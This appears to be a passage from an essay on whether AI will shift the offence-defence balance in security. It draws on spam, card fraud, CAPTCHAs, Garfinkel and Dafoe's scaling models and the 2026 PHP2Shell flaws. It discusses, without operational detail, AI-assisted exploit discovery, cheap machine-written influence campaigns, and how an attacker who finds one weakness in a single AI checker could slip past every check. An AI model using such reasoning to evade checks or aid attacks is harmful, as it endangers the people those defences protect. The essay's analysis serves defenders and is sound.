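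How long total spam took to recover depends on the source. Kaspersky reported that spam's share of email in the next quarter was about the same as in 2010, which suggests a full recovery within months. But the network company Cisco counted about 300 billion spam messages a day in June 2010 and 40 billion in June 2011. If legitimate mail had stayed constant, a fall that large would have reduced the share Kaspersky measured to about 38%, so the two companies can't have been measuring the same mail. Not all of the decline Cisco measured was due to Rustock's shutdown, because SpamIt, an affiliate programme that paid many of the largest pharmacy spammers, had closed in autumn 2010.

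It makes sense that losing a sponsor would have a longer effect than losing a host, since a spammer who loses only the servers still has someone willing to pay for the next campaign, while one with working servers but no sponsor has nothing to sell. But two shutdowns and one closure are too few to establish this, especially since filters were improving at the same time.

### What spam earns and what it costs everyone else

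The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), used results like these to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, mainly in wasted time and spending on defences. Spam therefore cost society about $100 for every dollar it earned. For car theft, they put the figure at $7 to $30.

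The true ratio could be higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States while the revenue is worldwide, and the attackers spent much of that revenue on their own expenses. But the cost estimate depends heavily on the value given to a few seconds of each person's time. It also includes the cost of filters, so some cost would remain if spammers gave up, unless everyone trusted them not to come back.

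Defenders could afford to spend many times what the attackers earned, and they did. A steady rate of spam in the inbox is therefore not evidence that the two sides were equally capable, because a large industry may just have been holding off a small one.

### How far attackers' costs explain the stable results

If anyone can enter the spam business, people will keep entering until the least profitable spammer only breaks even. A better filter then stops some messages directly and also makes some campaigns unprofitable, so nobody sends them. This would help explain the long fall in spam's share of email after 2009.

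This remains an inference, because none of these studies measured how many spammers entered or left the business. The evidence is stronger for pressure applied outside the detector. Disconnecting one hosting company, McColo, reduced spam by two thirds in a day, which no new filter has done. A software company's persistent complaints shut down most of a trade in counterfeit software that had survived years of filtering. But spam returned to its earlier level within months of the McColo shutdown, and account sellers recovered much of their business within weeks. Only the software company's complaints remained effective for as long as the researchers watched, and the company kept making them.

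Filters and outside pressure also work better together. Losing $1 million at a bank ruins a seller whose profits are already thin because filters block most of his advertising. If ten times as many messages got through, he might treat the loss as an ordinary business expense. The most plausible explanation of the stable results for bulk spam is therefore that filters kept income low while other measures kept costs up. This explanation is much less plausible for invoice fraud, which pays well even when most attempts fail.

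### Attackers who do not need a profit

The argument assumes attackers stop when they lose money. A government that wants to drown out its critics, or a group that wants to spread its ideas, has a budget and expects no revenue. Thomas and colleagues mention that attackers have used fake Twitter accounts to censor political speech. Such an attack involved no sale, so there was no merchant account to close.

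Costs still limit the size of these attackers' campaigns. At 4 cents per account, an attacker can buy 250,000 accounts for $10,000. If the platform suspends 90% of them on arrival, the remaining 25,000 may be enough to flood a discussion for a day, but each has effectively cost 40 cents. A commercial spammer might give up after that tenfold increase, whereas a government can accept a smaller campaign or spend more.

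Cheaper writing also helps such attackers more than it would have helped Storm. A political campaign may need thousands of posts that read as if different people wrote them, and paying people to write them can use up most of the budget. If a language model cuts that cost by 90%, the campaign can publish up to ten times as much for the same money.

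## How far the record carries over to equally capable AI attackers and defenders

While attackers and defenders both improved, bulk spam became rarer, card-fraud rates mostly stayed level or fell, and people kept using email, payment cards and social networks. This record gives some support to the view that losses will stay about where they are if AI attackers and defenders are equally capable. But better detectors were only part of what kept these contests tolerable. Refunds, arrests and attackers' need for profit also helped, and a future contest may lack them.

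### Why equal AI might cancel out

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). Tabarrok finds little evidence that new technology has much shifted the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor come to endanger a large part of the online economy. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a million-fold with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. The rate of death in war shows almost no trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance.

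He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender, so a new tool that makes hacking easier also makes hackers easier to hack. This explanation fits rival governments better than it fits spam. Mail providers' business doesn't depend on breaking into spammers' servers, so a tool that made that easier would help them little. If spam has been stable, there is probably another reason.

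Tabarrok's measures also track the balance between attack and defence only loosely. Ben Stewart replied to him that deaths in war depend on much besides the ease of attack, and that castles favoured defenders until cannons arrived. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, one commenter gave encryption as an example of a very large shift. A few centuries ago a single expert had a decent chance of breaking a code, whereas today anyone can download encryption that no government is known to be able to break. Total losses can therefore stay level while the balance in one contest changes completely, as it did for counterfeit cards once payment cards had chips.

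The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. He reasons that attackers already use computers to act quickly and on a large scale. Defenders rely more on people to tell real attacks from false alarms and decide how to respond, and people are slow and get bored. AI can take over the tasks that were holding defenders back. Schneier adds that AI will probably also create new asymmetries that nobody can foresee.

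His argument works less well when the people causing the delay are customers. A bank can replace an analyst with a program, but it still has to wait for the cardholder to notice a strange charge.

### What happens as both sides invest more

In the earlier switching model, speeding up both sides by the same factor doesn't change the average catch rate. But AI also lets both sides do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together.

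In one of their models, a piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and fixes them. As long as neither number is larger than N,

expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
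|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Once the defender finds most flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Equal growth in effort therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender also does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might make more likely. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, so in practice the defender has to find old ones faster than programmers create new ones.

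Defenders can't always close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship fires two interceptors at every missile and each works 90% of the time, 1% of the missiles get past. On average, that is one missile in an attack of 100 and ten in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship has ten times as many interceptors in the larger attack. To reduce the share that gets past, the ship needs more accurate interceptors or more of them for each missile, so growing at the same pace as the attacker isn't enough.

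Some contests over spam and fraud involved a limited number of weaknesses, such as the ways to copy a magnetic stripe or forge a signature made with a short key, and defenders closed them. In others, the number of successful attacks grows with the number of attempts. If a filter judges each message separately and misses a fixed share of scam messages, and AI lets scammers send ten times as many, ten times as many will arrive, however many computers the provider adds.

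Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to future work, but there seems to be no limit to the number of lies that could persuade somebody to send money. Marcel D, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, built a rough simulation of a contest between an attacker and a defender. When there were very many places to attack, multiplying both sides' budgets by the same factor helped the attacker, because the defender hardly ever looked where the attacker did.

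### Which conditions a future contest would keep

Attackers and defenders were rarely equal in ability. Card issuers had neural networks in 1992, while *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) dates the first research on attacking with AI to 2008, when it was used against CAPTCHAs. Most criminals did not use AI until late 2022. Defenders also had far more money, at least against spam. A contest between equals would remove the defenders' lead and so help attackers. CAPTCHAs are the clearest case in which attackers' programs caught up, and the defence lost.

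The best evidence for the cancelling argument comes from the years since 2022. Both sides have had language models, and spam's share of email and the British card-fraud rate have stayed nearly flat. But the period is short, and British losses from authorised fraud fell during it before rising almost to their 2021 level. Equal technology also doesn't guarantee equal access. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that people with little access to AI can't use it to defend themselves, though others can still use it against them.

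Large defenders also had plenty of labelled data, because millions of users reported spam and disputed charges. They would still get many labels for bulk abuse, since an AI attacker who sends a million messages gives a million people the chance to report them. Attacks that are designed for a single target, or that the victim never notices, would not produce many labels. In ad fraud, where reliable labels were scarce, defenders couldn't establish whether the problem was growing. Losing the labels favours the attacker, but AI makes the loss less serious. In the test by Toth and colleagues, Gemini recognised most phishing without special training for the task.

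Defenders also had the advantage of controlling the channel. When Google required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, the senders had to comply or lose access to Gmail's users. Nobody has that power over millions of independently run web servers. A company that offers an AI model only through its own service can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do so once anyone can download the model.

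Many losses were also small or repairable. People delete spam, platforms remove fake accounts, and banks often refund stolen money, which spreads the loss even when nobody recovers the money. But nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again or recall an engineered virus. When losses are irreversible, each of a detector's mistakes does far more harm, even if the detector is just as accurate. Irreversible losses also make it harder to learn from mistakes. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on catastrophic risks, argues that technologies usually become safer because people try early versions and correct what goes wrong, which isn't an option when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

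The spammers who ran Storm needed a profit, so they would have had to stop if delivery had fallen far enough. An attacker who only wants to cause damage doesn't need a profit, so a lack of sales wouldn't stop him. In reply to Tabarrok's claim that all attackers are also defenders, the commenter Wei Dai pointed out that somebody who wants to destroy the world with an engineered weapon has nothing to defend. Such an attacker still has to pay for each attempt, but AI can make attempts cheaper, so defenders would also lose the advantage that the spammers' need for profit gave them.

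Law and identity checks did much of what filters couldn't. Courts seized servers, banks closed merchants' accounts, and signatures showed who had sent a message. Defenders can extend some of these measures to AI agents, as Cloudflare has with its scheme for signed requests, so this is probably the condition they can do most to preserve. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hostile AI would have an advantage because it can break the law while defensive AI has to obey it. Mail providers already had this disadvantage against spammers. The new difficulty would be an attacker that arrest or a closed bank account can't stop, such as a program with no identifiable owner.

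Finally, defenders had time to retrain. SpamAssassin's developers took two or three years to catch up with the most common kind of spam, and in the meantime users were mostly just annoyed. Finm, a commenter in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, pointed out that speeding up both sides helps the attacker if some part of the defence takes a fixed time. An attack that does all its damage within an hour is over before anyone can retrain a detector on it. The attacker keeps this advantage unless AI also removes the delay, as Schneier hoped it would.

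Losing any of these conditions would mostly help attackers, but that is partly because they all helped defenders in the past. Defenders also had handicaps that AI could remove. The bank in the earlier example had about 5,000 false alarms. If an AI system could investigate an alarm for three cents, checking all 5,000 would cost $150, and the bank could afford to look into many more suspicious payments. Losing several conditions is therefore a reason to doubt that the old results will continue, but it doesn't establish that attackers will win.

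### When one success is enough

Suppose a detector stops 99.9% of attempts, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. Then

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

On average, one attempt succeeds. That is harmless for spam, since even 1,000 delivered messages would earn only about three cents at the rate Storm's messages did. But if a single success shuts down a power grid or releases a pathogen, a detector with a 63% chance of letting at least one attempt through is almost useless, even though its error rate is as good as that of the best spam filters.

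| Share of attempts stopped | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If attackers make ten times as many attempts and the detector's miss rate falls to a tenth, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds stays at 63%. Equal progress in this sense cancels out, but the risk may have been unacceptable from the start. To keep it below 1%, a defender facing 1,000 attempts can miss no more than about one in 100,000.

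One reader of Tabarrok's essay observed that it doesn't matter whether deaths tend to return to their usual level if a single swing is large enough to kill everyone. Tabarrok allowed that this pattern might fail beyond certain thresholds.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones seldom are. If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of the same message, the filter will probably pass all of them or none, and the chance that any get through could be close to 0.1%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did when they sent test messages.

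A defender can also limit the number of attempts. If being caught once stops an attacker for good, the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt to get through at all, and the chance of that is 0.1%. It would then take about 690 separate attackers to reach an even chance of at least one success. Arrests and identity checks may therefore do more to prevent rare disasters than improving the detector further. They matter less if the attacker is a program that somebody can copy and restart under a new name.

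Some serious attacks also require several steps, and the defender may be able to detect each one. If an attack takes five steps and the defender independently catches half of the remaining attackers at each step, only about 3% finish. The figure is this low only if the steps are hard in different ways. If the same AI model is used to check all five steps, an attacker who finds one weakness in it may get past every check.

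Higher stakes also justify blocking on weaker evidence. Sahami and colleagues set their spam filter's threshold as if a false positive were 999 times as bad as a miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the defender should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. A mail provider that did this would lose its customers. A laboratory that sells synthetic DNA might be able to do it, because its customers can wait while somebody checks a suspicious order. The error rates of spam filters are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector could perform where defenders would accept many more false alarms.

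### Services that closed and defences that failed

The four contests have long records because email, card payments, online advertising and social networks survived. A small forum that closed because spam overwhelmed it doesn't have a 20-year series of spam rates. Suppose fraud forces nine out of ten new payment services to close, and the tenth survives with a fraud rate of 6 basis points. Anyone who studies only the survivor will find a rate of 6 basis points, the same as if all ten had survived at that rate.

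People also choose what to expose to attack. Tabarrok cites the small share of the online economy that viruses endanger as evidence of a stable balance. One of his readers replied that this is close to a tautology, because people wouldn't have put so many valuable things online if they couldn't mostly defend them. With weaker defences, the internet would have been smaller and less important, and its losses might still have looked modest for its size. Similarly, a bank that can't control fraud on instant transfers can lower the limit on them, which may keep its fraud rate low but deprives customers of a convenient way to make larger payments.

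The same problem is worse for disasters, because nobody would be collecting data if a war or an engineered disease had destroyed civilisation. Replying to Tabarrok, the writer Gwern made the related point that engineers could probably build nuclear bombs far more destructive than any in the historical data. Governments have had little use for such bombs, so their absence from the data doesn't show that they are impossible.

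There are good reasons to doubt that the defenders' record looks strong only because it leaves out services that failed. Individual defences did fail, but the services continued. Websites replaced distorted letters with other checks, and banks replaced magnetic stripes with chips. Email, cards, advertising and social networks are among the largest services on the internet, not a few lucky survivors out of hundreds of similar ones, and attackers had every reason to concentrate on them. If AI defeats one detector, defenders will probably look for another way to protect the service.

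The reply is convincing for services like these, where defenders had time to look for a replacement. People can struggle to read distorted letters for years while website owners choose something better, and fake accounts do each user very little harm in the meantime. The reply is much less convincing for an attack that could destroy what the defence protects before anyone designs a replacement.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

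A recent security emergency gives an idea of what happens when AI enters a contest with higher stakes. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but these weren't fixed because nobody could see how to exploit them. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help them work out how (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a website's server without logging in.

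Calif told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, about the flaws, and a small group kept them secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The plan was to protect the largest web hosts before the fix was published. But on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers appeared on forums, and Calif mistakenly released a video of its attack working. PHP's developers published the fix the next day, earlier than planned. Website operators around the world took services offline as a precaution while they installed it.

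Attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and mass activity began shortly after the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Whittaker says the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. It isn't known whether they used AI. But the wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker and others had expected didn't come at first. He credits the secrecy, which largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting the bugs.

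The case supports part of the optimistic argument. Researchers used AI to find the way in and reported it, with a lead of about ten weeks over the first known attacks. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), AI also helped defenders test the fixes. Security researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, so a defender who looks first can fix them, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

It also shows where that model is too simple. In the model, a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. But the PHP flaws remained usable for weeks after defenders had found them, and they still are on servers whose owners haven't installed the fix. If both sides find all ten flaws in a program and the owners of 80% of servers install the repairs, the attacker can still use all ten on the other 20%, whereas in the model he could use none.

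The slow part was mostly the work done by people. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the PHP Foundation said that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one flaw for months. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report themselves before reaching a verdict. Whittaker adds that reports are increasing while the number of contributors is about the same. So far, AI has also given these defenders more of the kind of work that Schneier expected it to relieve them of.

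The October release did not end the problem. Two days later somebody disclosed another serious flaw, and on 19 November, almost four weeks after that disclosure, PHP's developers were still preparing the fix. Later that day they released fixes for seven critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). If AI keeps finding old flaws faster than people introduce new ones, this could be a difficult stage before defenders catch up. It could also continue indefinitely, because programmers keep writing new code.

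One case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In this case, AI turned bugs that researchers had been unable to exploit into a way to take over servers, so knowing that nobody has exploited a flaw is less reassuring than it used to be. The mild outcome is much weaker evidence about how often such emergencies end in disaster, because even if half of them did, we could easily have seen a mild one.

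People also disagree about how close it came. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The quiet week could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that thousands of website operators prevented an attack by installing the fix or going offline in time.
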